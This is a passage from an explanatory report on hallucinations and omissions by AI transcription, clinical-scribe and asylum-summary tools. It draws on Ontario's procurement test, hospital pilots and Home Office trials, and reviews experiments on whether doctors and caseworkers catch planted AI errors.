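The same team published a follow-up in June 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, before that update. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared Whisper with services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft and Rev AI on 6,185 longer clips. It found hallucinations only in Whisper's transcripts, at a rate of at least 0.9%. Speakers with aphasia supplied 70% of the clips but 53 of the 56 confirmed hallucinations. The follow-up provides better evidence about the rival services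 than the earlier study. Koenecke and colleagues also found no hallucinations in the rivals' transcripts, but they checked only the 187 clips on which Whisper had failed, so they would have missed any rival's failures on other clips.

More recent tests often use recordings with no speech. Whisper often produces text for these anyway, and how often depends on the sounds the testers choose. It did so in 40.3% of 301,317 runs in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), and on 99.97% of the clips of city noise in *Calm-Whisper* (2025). These results are compatible with the 1.4% from the interviews, where someone was speaking most of the time.

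Whisper is no longer the only speech model with this problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four others wrote text for 25% to 36% of the files in a set of noise recordings, with Qwen3-ASR at 25.2%. But in *NIM4-ASR* (2026), a version of Qwen3-ASR hallucinated on only 0.014% of samples of ordinary English speech, a rate 1,800 times lower. A hospital or court would learn little from either figure without knowing how much of its own audio was silence or noise, such as traffic or shuffling papers.

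Engineers have found ways to reduce these errors. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting the signals inside Whisper while it was running cut the hallucination rate of its large version on recordings without speech from 86.88% to 27.33%, and made its transcripts of real speech only slightly worse. OpenAI reports that a transcription model it released in December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than an older version of Whisper in an internal test with background noise and silence. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk depends on how often the older version hallucinated. If it wrote text for 40% of the clips, the newer model would still do so for 4%.

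Many organisations have not moved to the newer models, although the change can be small for recorded audio. OpenAI's *migrating from whisper to gpt transcribe* tells developers that they can keep their existing set-up and replace the model name. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as still the system in everyday use, regardless of how newer models rank. It adds that developers have used Whisper's transcripts to train other speech models, which may inherit its faults. The 2023 results are therefore out of date for the best products, but perhaps not for the software that a particular clinic or police force uses.

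### Why the unit of counting matters

An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and then summarises it, and it can hallucinate at either stage. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied the summarising stage by checking 12,999 sentences that language models had written in clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 191. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

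The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%. Researchers have to measure omissions against what people said in the consultation, because an omitted fact does not appear in the note. The two percentages therefore have different bases and cannot be added to give a total error rate.

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a doctor signs whole notes, not single sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely, then the chance that a note of 30 sentences contains at least one is

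1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about 36% of such notes would contain a hallucination, and by the same method about 18% would contain a major one. The risk of any hallucination rises with length, from 14% for a 10-sentence note to 59% for a 60-sentence note. A patient with ten notes of 30 sentences each would be almost certain to have a hallucination in at least one of them.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they probably are not. One misunderstanding can produce several false sentences, as when a scribe mishears the name of a drug and repeats it in the patient's history, the assessment and the plan. A noisy recording or a complicated case can also cause many errors in one note and none in the next. The audit *One note in three* supports this, since a single correction would often have fixed several of the errors it found.

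Clustering of this kind lowers the share of notes affected. If 100 notes of 30 sentences each had hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, about 44 sentences would be affected. Spread by chance, they would appear in about 36 notes. If they always came in groups of four, they would appear in only 11, so fewer patients would bear all the errors. The speech tests suggest that some patients are more likely than others to be affected. Someone with aphasia may repeatedly get a faulty transcript even when the average for all patients looks reassuring.

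Speech engineers usually count in a smaller unit still. Their standard measure, the word error rate, is

(words substituted + words inserted + words deleted) ÷ words actually spoken

An invented sentence of ten words in a hearing of 2,000 words adds only half a percentage point to the word error rate. The rate also doesn't reflect whether an error changes the meaning. In an example from Mei and colleagues, transcribing "the metrics" as either "metrics" or "the mets" gives an error rate of 50%, but only "metrics" keeps the sense. A vendor can therefore quote a low word error rate for a system that occasionally invents a threat or a diagnosis.

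Asgari and colleagues' result is also at the low end of the published range. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies differ in their tasks, models and units, so the range does not show that some tools are forty times worse than others. The research behind it is also narrow. Of the 30 studies in a review the checklist cites, only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions that had supplied its development data, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

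A hallucination rate is also hard to judge without knowing how well people do the same job. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites one comparison in which language models' summaries were as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. A model's summary can be better overall even if it contains errors that no careful doctor would make.

### Ontario's test of AI scribes

In an unusually broad test of commercial scribes, Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of consultations. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with the recordings. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, they found errors in the notes from all 20 products the agency later approved. Besides the findings of "no masses" described earlier, the nine products that fabricated content added steps to treatment plans, such as blood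 tests or a referral for therapy, that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Of the 17 products that missed details about the patient's mental health, six did so in both tests.

The Ontario test counted a product as faulty if either of its two notes contained a fabrication. Nine of the 20 products (45%) were faulty, but this result is much closer to Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% than it seems. If all 20 products were equally reliable and errors were independent, a 26% chance of a fabrication in each note would be enough to make 45% of the products fail at least once in two attempts. If the notes were 30 sentences long, that would mean a fabrication in about 1% of sentences. The same performance could therefore be reported as 45%, 26% or 1%. This does not prove that the Ontario products matched the models Asgari and colleagues tested, since the recordings and definitions were different.

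Two recordings are too few to rank the products or reliably estimate their error rates. The conditions may also have favoured the vendors, who produced the notes unsupervised and sent them in. They had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. Supply Ontario has agreed to consider live demonstrations in future.

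The errors had little influence on which products won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, or about 4% of the score, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Bidders needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe that scored zero for accuracy could still have passed. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, replying that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems.

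An Ontario minister replied to the audit that the errors had occurred in testing, not in the care of patients. That is correct, since the consultations were simulated and the audit did not count injured patients. But a test before purchase is meant to keep faulty products away from patients, and this one could not do that because a product could pass with no points for accuracy. The minister's reply also depends heavily on doctors correcting a scribe's draft before relying on it, as they are supposed to. OntarioMD, which advises the province's doctors on technology, issued guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the scribes did not have to include a step in which the doctor confirmed having done so.

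The test cannot show how many errors reach real patients' final records, and the number could be higher or lower than the results suggest. A real consultation may involve a crying child, a strong accent or two people talking at once, which a scripted recording may not include. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not require test results, so the scores do not show whether the products work less well for some groups of patients. Vendors can also update their software after approval, which may improve or worsen it. The evaluators did not compare the scribes' notes with doctors' own notes, which also contain mistakes.

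The number of hallucinations that reach signed notes depends largely on how carefully doctors read the drafts. If 36% of drafts contain a hallucination, as in the calculation above, and doctors catch four out of every five false sentences, about 8% of the signed notes will still contain one. If they catch only one in five, the figure is 30%. Tests of the drafts alone cannot distinguish between these outcomes, so researchers also need pilots in working clinics and experiments on the reviewers.

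## What pilots of tools in real use found

Pilots in clinics and offices test a tool on real patients and real asylum interviews rather than simulated recordings. But they lack the main strength of a controlled test, a correct answer prepared in advance to compare the output with. The tool's users often judge its accuracy instead, sometimes from memory.

### Errors that doctors noticed

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at UC Davis Health, a university hospital system in California, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts, recording any errors and how much harm each could cause if nobody corrected it. Most rated fewer, for a total of 356 drafts, or 4.7% of those produced.

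The doctors found omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. Like the Ontario auditor, they counted an error as a hallucination only if the scribe had made something up. A separate category, found in 9.3% of drafts, covered things somebody did say but the scribe included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. In one case, the scribe listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when it was the spouse's.

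Most of the errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that the doctor thought could cause serious harm. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious before any corrections.

The true rate of hallucination may be higher than 11.5%, because the doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and did not check it against a recording. A doctor would probably remember that a patient did not have diabetes, but might not remember whether they had discussed smoking. The doctors had also volunteered for the pilot, and their ratings of harm were personal judgements.

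According to figures from the scribe's vendor, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 notes and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An unedited note may have needed no changes, and Taylor and colleagues do not report whether the doctors corrected the errors they rated, so the pilot does not establish how many serious errors reached patients' records.

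A trial in Australia produced a much higher figure, but it is a share of clinicians, not of consultations. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) followed 100 clinicians who used a scribe in 7,499 outpatient consultations on the Gold Coast in 2024. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, blood pressure readings and patients' living arrangements.

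The 47% is the share of clinicians who reported seeing at least one hallucination, not the share of notes that contained one. Participants averaged 75 consultations each, so if they noticed every hallucination, a rate of just under 1% of notes would be enough to produce that figure. If they missed some, the rate would be higher. About four people said hallucinations happened frequently. More than half of the participants did not answer the survey, and their experiences may have been better or worse.

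One doctor in the trial said, "I'm just trusting what it wrote down if I can't recall", and added that double-checking a note could take as long as writing it.

Memon and colleagues also state that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's output without modification. The figure comes from a measure of how many words the draft and final note shared across 21 pairs, not from a count of unchanged notes. A high overlap can hide an important change. In one example, the draft advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The doctor kept that line but added an instruction to continue a daily dose of the antibiotic amoxicillin until surgery.

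### Time saved and burnout

The main argument for AI scribes is that doctors spend too much of their day writing notes. Some of the best evidence that scribes save time comes from records software, which logs how long doctors spend on each task. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, studied 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii who produced more than 25,600 notes with a scribe called Abridge between December 2024 and February 2025. Among the 45 who used it for at least 60% of their notes, time spent writing notes fell from 66 to 53 minutes a day. The study had no control group, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed.

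The clinicians themselves reported larger time savings. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. But the software's logs showed that out-of-hours work among the heaviest users fell only from 27 to 24 minutes a day, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey covered all the clinicians, while the logs covered only the heaviest users, but Harvey and colleagues accept that clinicians may have misjudged the time they saved.

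The same caution applies to their judgements of accuracy. The clinicians audited 494 of their own notes. On a five-point scale for accuracy, they gave 86.6% of the notes one of the top two scores and 4.7% one of the bottom two. These scores measure how satisfied the clinicians were, and a note with one dangerous sentence could still score well. Clinicians also reported problems when the conversation was not in English, but the researchers did not measure how much worse the notes were.

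A scribe may relieve stress even if it saves little time. The Hawaiian clinicians' average rating of the mental demand of note-writing fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a 20-point scale. The number reporting burnout fell from 47 to 40, which was not statistically significant, though other studies have found significant reductions.

Larger bodies of evidence also suggest a modest saving. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, although results varied widely and most of the studies were weak. Harvey and colleagues cite a year-long study at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, in which scribes saved 15,700 hours. Ekstrom puts the number of consultations at about 2.5 million, so the average saving was about 23 seconds per consultation.

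In England, a scribe built into the electronic health record did not save its users a material amount of time. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, interviewed 45 people, including doctors, secretaries, managers and vendors, and watched 16 hours of consultations. Doctors and secretaries spent the time they gained removing irrelevant detail and adding facts the scribe had missed, such as drug doses. One GP needed five minutes to read the scribe's account of a patient's previous visit, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. Nobody interviewed supported a full rollout yet, though most were cautiously optimistic.

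In the English pilot, researchers returned to the users only three to five weeks after the start, when many were still learning the system, and did not measure an error rate. Users who already knew a rival, stand-alone scribe generally preferred it, so some of the trouble came from this product. Cresswell and colleagues also cite another British study in which the average consultation fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes.

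Scribes can also improve the consultation. Doctors in England and Australia said they could pay more attention to patients. Of 22 Australian patients surveyed, 68% said their doctor spent more time talking to them and less looking at the screen. However, the doctors handed out the survey themselves, so they may have chosen patients who were happy with the visit. In England, some doctors began to speak in an exaggerated way so the scribe would record them correctly, and one said it made them "a bit more robotic".

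Measuring the time saved is not enough to tell whether an AI scribe is safe, because doctors save time both when drafts need no correction and when they sign faulty drafts without reading them.

### AI notes and doctors' notes from the same visit

Doctors' own notes contain mistakes too. Before their main trial, Memon and colleagues ran the scribe silently in five clinics while doctors wrote their notes as usual. A senior clinician on the project team then scored 18 pairs of AI and doctors' notes, with access to a transcript of each consultation. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.6. The scribe's biggest advantages were in organisation (4.67 out of 5 against 3.89) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94).

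The doctors scored higher than the AI scribe on only one of the eight criteria, accuracy, with 4.83 against 4.67. Across 18 notes, that difference is three points in total, too few to establish that either was more accurate. The AI notes scored 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, but the clinician did not score the doctors' notes on this. The comparison is therefore evidence that the scribe wrote fuller and tidier notes, but not that it invented less than a doctor would.

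The results also call for caution because only one person, a clinician who worked on the project, scored the notes. The scribe had also produced the transcript used to check them, so a misheard drug name could appear in both. On the other hand, the clinician scored the AI notes before any doctor had corrected them, and a corrected draft might combine the scribe's thoroughness with the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

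A scribe that works from the conversation alone will also omit facts that the doctor knows but nobody says aloud, even if it never makes a mistake. In the main trial, doctors told interviewers that they added earlier diagnoses from the patient's records and the precise wording of scan results, which they had explained to the patient only in general terms.

Ekstrom examined six prominent evaluations of AI scribes in real use and found no structured comparison of how well human and AI notes preserve the patient's story. Such comparisons may exist elsewhere, since Ekstrom worked alone and chose the six as illustrations.

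### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, tested two AI tools on real asylum cases in 2024. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's country by finding and summarising the department's policy documents. The department designed both tools as aids, and caseworkers still had to open the full policy document before relying on it. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the design and main results.

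| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
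| Would continue using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not publish separate figures for false statements and omissions, so the 9% is not a hallucination rate.

This screening was sensible because the pilot involved real people's claims. But the pilot therefore tested the tool together with specialists who removed its worst output. The results for decision quality and users' confidence are weak evidence of what happens when caseworkers receive every summary. The reported time saving also excludes the specialists' work.

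Even after the screening, six of the 26 users who answered the survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. The survey after the second phase received six replies, too few for the Home Office to use. Caseworkers trusted the policy search tool more, with 79% confident that it represented the documents accurately and 5% (two people) not confident.

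The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time that caseworkers without the tool spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that the average review fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool can save time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. They may have done so, but someone who already knows the outline of a case can also read the full transcript faster. Users described the summary as a refresher, and some saved little time because it did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, although including them would have made errors much easier to find.

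The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions, because a similar proportion passed its internal quality checks with and without them. It did not publish how many decisions it checked. Even if it had checked every logged case in the summary pilot and half had passed, the uncertainty in the comparison would have been about 11 percentage points either way. The summaries could therefore have made decisions noticeably worse or better without the Home Office detecting it.

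None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence, because someone misled by a summary would not know it. The Home Office acknowledged that it had chosen offices that were available rather than representative, that caseworkers had recorded their own times, and that the numbers were too small to test fully for different effects on different groups of applicants. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and doing a full evaluation afterwards.

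### From the pilots to everyday use

The Home Office announced the rollout of both tools in April 2025, the day before it published the evaluation. In its press release, quoted in EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, it said the technology could save up to an hour per case. That equals the sum of the two average savings, 23 and 37 minutes, although these came from different offices testing different tools.

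All caseworkers had the policy search tool from July 2025. On 20 April 2026, Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that the summary tool was not yet in operational use (*Asylum*, 2026). Asked about error rates, he gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. The summary tool went live on 27 April.

Another member of Parliament had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. He added that the department was setting up expert testing and an inbox for reporting errors, as it had for the search tool. He did not mention the safeguard used in the pilot, which was to check each summary before a caseworker saw it. Alsherif and Deen (2026), whose briefing *AI in Asylum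 Decisions* calls for both tools to be suspended, add that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original material. Norris's answer does not contradict this, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, according to the department's reply to a freedom of information request, quoted by Illingworth. The specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again, about 15% of the original 203. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the campaign group considers both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

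The results are hard to compare directly because the tests were different. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In 2026, a summary failed if it scored badly for factual consistency or if specialists thought it was not useful for getting to know the case, so an accurate summary could still fail. Specialists also scored whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score for this alone could not make it fail. The figures show that a substantial share of summaries in live use fell below the department's own standard, but not how many contained a hallucination or whether the tool had become worse.

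The sample was also small, at 0.3% of all the summaries generated, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. That figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over four months, but the tool went live only at the end of April, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The inbox for reporting errors received seven messages in four months. If 15% of summaries were faulty and the estimated caseload is roughly right, caseworkers received thousands of faulty summaries and either failed to notice most of the faults or did not report them.

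Monitoring of the policy search tool has weakened. According to EIN, Norris said in April 2026 that experts were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. The Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask, so it can still audit them.

The promised savings have not appeared in the overall figures either. The Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain this, so it does not show that the tools slowed decisions.

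Outsiders still have little information with which to check the pilots. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by the British information regulator, allowed the Home Office to withhold further information about its evaluation of them. In October the Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). While choosing topics for next year's inspections, the borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information.

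### Errors in asylum decisions without AI

The best argument for the asylum tools is that the existing system makes many mistakes. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a European database on asylum systems, reports that only 52% of asylum decisions met the Home Office's own standards in 2024. It also cites the National Audit Office, the British public spending watchdog, which reported that 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025 contained significant errors or errors serious enough for the decision to fail.

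*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that the department had missed its quality targets for more than two years. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, blamed causes including pressure to decide cases quickly, rushed recruitment and shortened training. EIN reports that annual turnover among caseworkers is 42.2%, and that those who left had typically spent only about 11 months in the job.

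A new caseworker facing a 50-page transcript and an unfamiliar country could plausibly make better decisions with a good summary and a quick way to find the right policy document. Faster decisions would also spare applicants months of uncertainty. But inexperienced staff under pressure to work quickly are probably the least likely to notice that a summary is wrong.

The high error rate in ordinary decisions does not show that AI summaries are more accurate than caseworkers, because the quality checks cover the whole decision, including how the caseworker applied the law, while a summary covers only what the applicant said. A direct test would be to give two groups of caseworkers the same transcripts, add unscreened AI summaries for one group, and count the factual mistakes in each group's written reasons.

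## Experiments on whether people catch the errors

When critics raise the problem of hallucination, public bodies usually reply that a person checks the output. The Ontario minister counted on doctors to correct their scribes' drafts, and the Home Office counts on caseworkers to read all the evidence. Researchers can test whether such checks work by planting errors in a model's output and measuring how often reviewers accept them. They are looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Most of these experiments have asked doctors to make a diagnosis, so their results apply more to advice than to summaries or drafts.

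### Doctors who received wrong advice

Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on each case, and could also use the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

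*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, give or take about six. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

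These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the cases in the flawed set contained none. If the two groups did equally well on the error-free cases, each planted error lowered scores on its case by about 28 points. Some doctors also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

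Experience gives some protection, though studies disagree about how much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a mammography experiment in which very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the software's suggestions were wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department at Columbia (DBMI), covers a *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 people, published in August 2026. It reports that a fluent explanation of a wrong skin diagnosis cut laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

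Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the advice affects accuracy. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers planted no errors but left in those that GPT-4 made. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. Those who saw a bare diagnosis, or a ranked list of five possible ones, did not score significantly higher.

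Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning helps doctors spot its mistakes, but their figures barely support this. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only its answer. Seeing the reasoning probably helped mostly when the model was right. When radiologists saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses, they gave the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These percentages include some radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided, and they are based on few cases, because the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

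Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice, and one who rejected all of it would catch every error but make the tool useless. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

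### Notes, legal work and casework

There is much less evidence on the documents that public bodies produce. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that checking reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is the best result for human review in the literature discussed here. But speech recognition is meant to reproduce the words spoken, so a checker knows what the text should contain. An AI scribe also selects and rephrases what was said, so the checker has more to judge.

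In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students had to find passages in legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and judge the quality of the complaints. Some students got a one-sentence AI summary, some got a complaint in which AI had highlighted important text, some got both, and a control group got neither. Highlighting alone made the students about 30% faster with no measurable loss in the quality of their work. Summaries alone changed neither speed nor quality. Students with both were faster than the control group but slower than those with highlighting alone. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the students would have noticed a false summary.

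An earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues cite used a task closer to the reviewer's job. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints for correctness. The average check fell from 148 seconds to 83 when the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary. The employees also said they trusted the summaries more. These changes are an improvement only if the employees still found the errors, which the reported result does not show because it concerns time.

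Comparable experiments with judges and police officers are hard to find. According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio did not change how long the reports took in a randomised trial, but this result does not show whether officers corrected the drafts. For benefits offices, *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. Caseworkers who decide asylum claims or benefits therefore have to rely on evidence about doctors. However, a doctor can notice that a suggested diagnosis makes no medical sense, while a caseworker's expertise does not help with an error like the one about the two brothers.

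### Why checking fails

People often judge a text by how well it reads. Human writers who are unsure of their facts tend to hesitate or contradict themselves, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. It also cites research that attributes automation bias to people having limited attention and giving less of it to a machine that seems to be working.

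Checking the tool's output takes up time that the office bought the tool to save. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. To check an asylum summary, a reviewer has to find one passage in a 50-page transcript. A reviewer who skips this step can check only whether the summary is clear and internally consistent, which a false summary can also be.

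Doctors may also check a scribe's note from memory instead of against a recording, as they did in the Californian and Australian pilots. Memory is probably weakest for routine details, such as a normal examination.

Omissions are even harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent, as *For the record* points out. Nothing in the text prompts them to look. Automated checkers have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for one checker, which tell a model to examine each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript. The model would therefore not examine a fact that was left out of the note.

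Carelessness only partly explains why people miss errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a simulation of drone warfare in which participants decided whether images showed civilians or enemy fighters. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Their first judgements were mostly right, but when the robot disagreed, they usually reversed them. They did so even though they appeared to take the task seriously and the researchers had shown them images of the children a strike could kill.

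### What helps reviewers

General warnings have a limited effect. Scientific American reports that researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources wrongly and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries significantly more often, but not the mathematics, partly because they were short of time and some already trusted it with numbers. In another experiment, cash for correct answers and feedback after each item each reduced reliance on faulty AI without eliminating it. The errors misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had 20 hours of training.

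Attaching a warning to each answer seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which was deliberately wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone.

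The true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. Because the doctors saw both aids together, the trial cannot separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. If all three models share a mistake, the doctor sees a wrong answer with a green light, which may be worse than no light.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The *Nature Medicine* study supports this, because even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The method works well for diagnosis, where a doctor can form a view from a short description of the case. It works badly for summaries, because a caseworker would have to read the transcript to form an independent view of the interview, and would then have little need of the summary. An office could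 use the method more selectively. For example, it could require caseworkers to find and copy out both conflicting passages before recording that an applicant has been inconsistent, which would have exposed the mistake in the asylum example.

Links to the source passage are probably the most common proposal. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, mention that Amazon's scribe software already links parts of the note to the transcript. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that such aids, like other explanations, reduce over-reliance if checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the interview at the passage about March replaces a long search with a few seconds of reading.

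But a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system. They judged whether each passage it cited supported that answer and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

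The danger was in cases where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. When doctors thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA, they kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25. When they thought at least one did, they kept it only 8 times out of 23. No passage could establish a wrong answer, but one about the right disease or drug could appear to. The doctors had already committed to an answer and had to look at the sources. Both are recommended aids, but they failed in most of the cases where doctors thought a passage supported CORA.

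The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the quality of the citations, so harder questions might account for part of the difference. Links may also work better for summaries than for medical advice, because it is usually easier to check whether a transcript contains a statement than whether a textbook passage supports a diagnosis. Links don't help readers catch omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to attach a link to. Highlighting the original, as in the experiment with law students, works slightly better for omissions, since readers still have the whole document in front of them and may notice what the software failed to mark.

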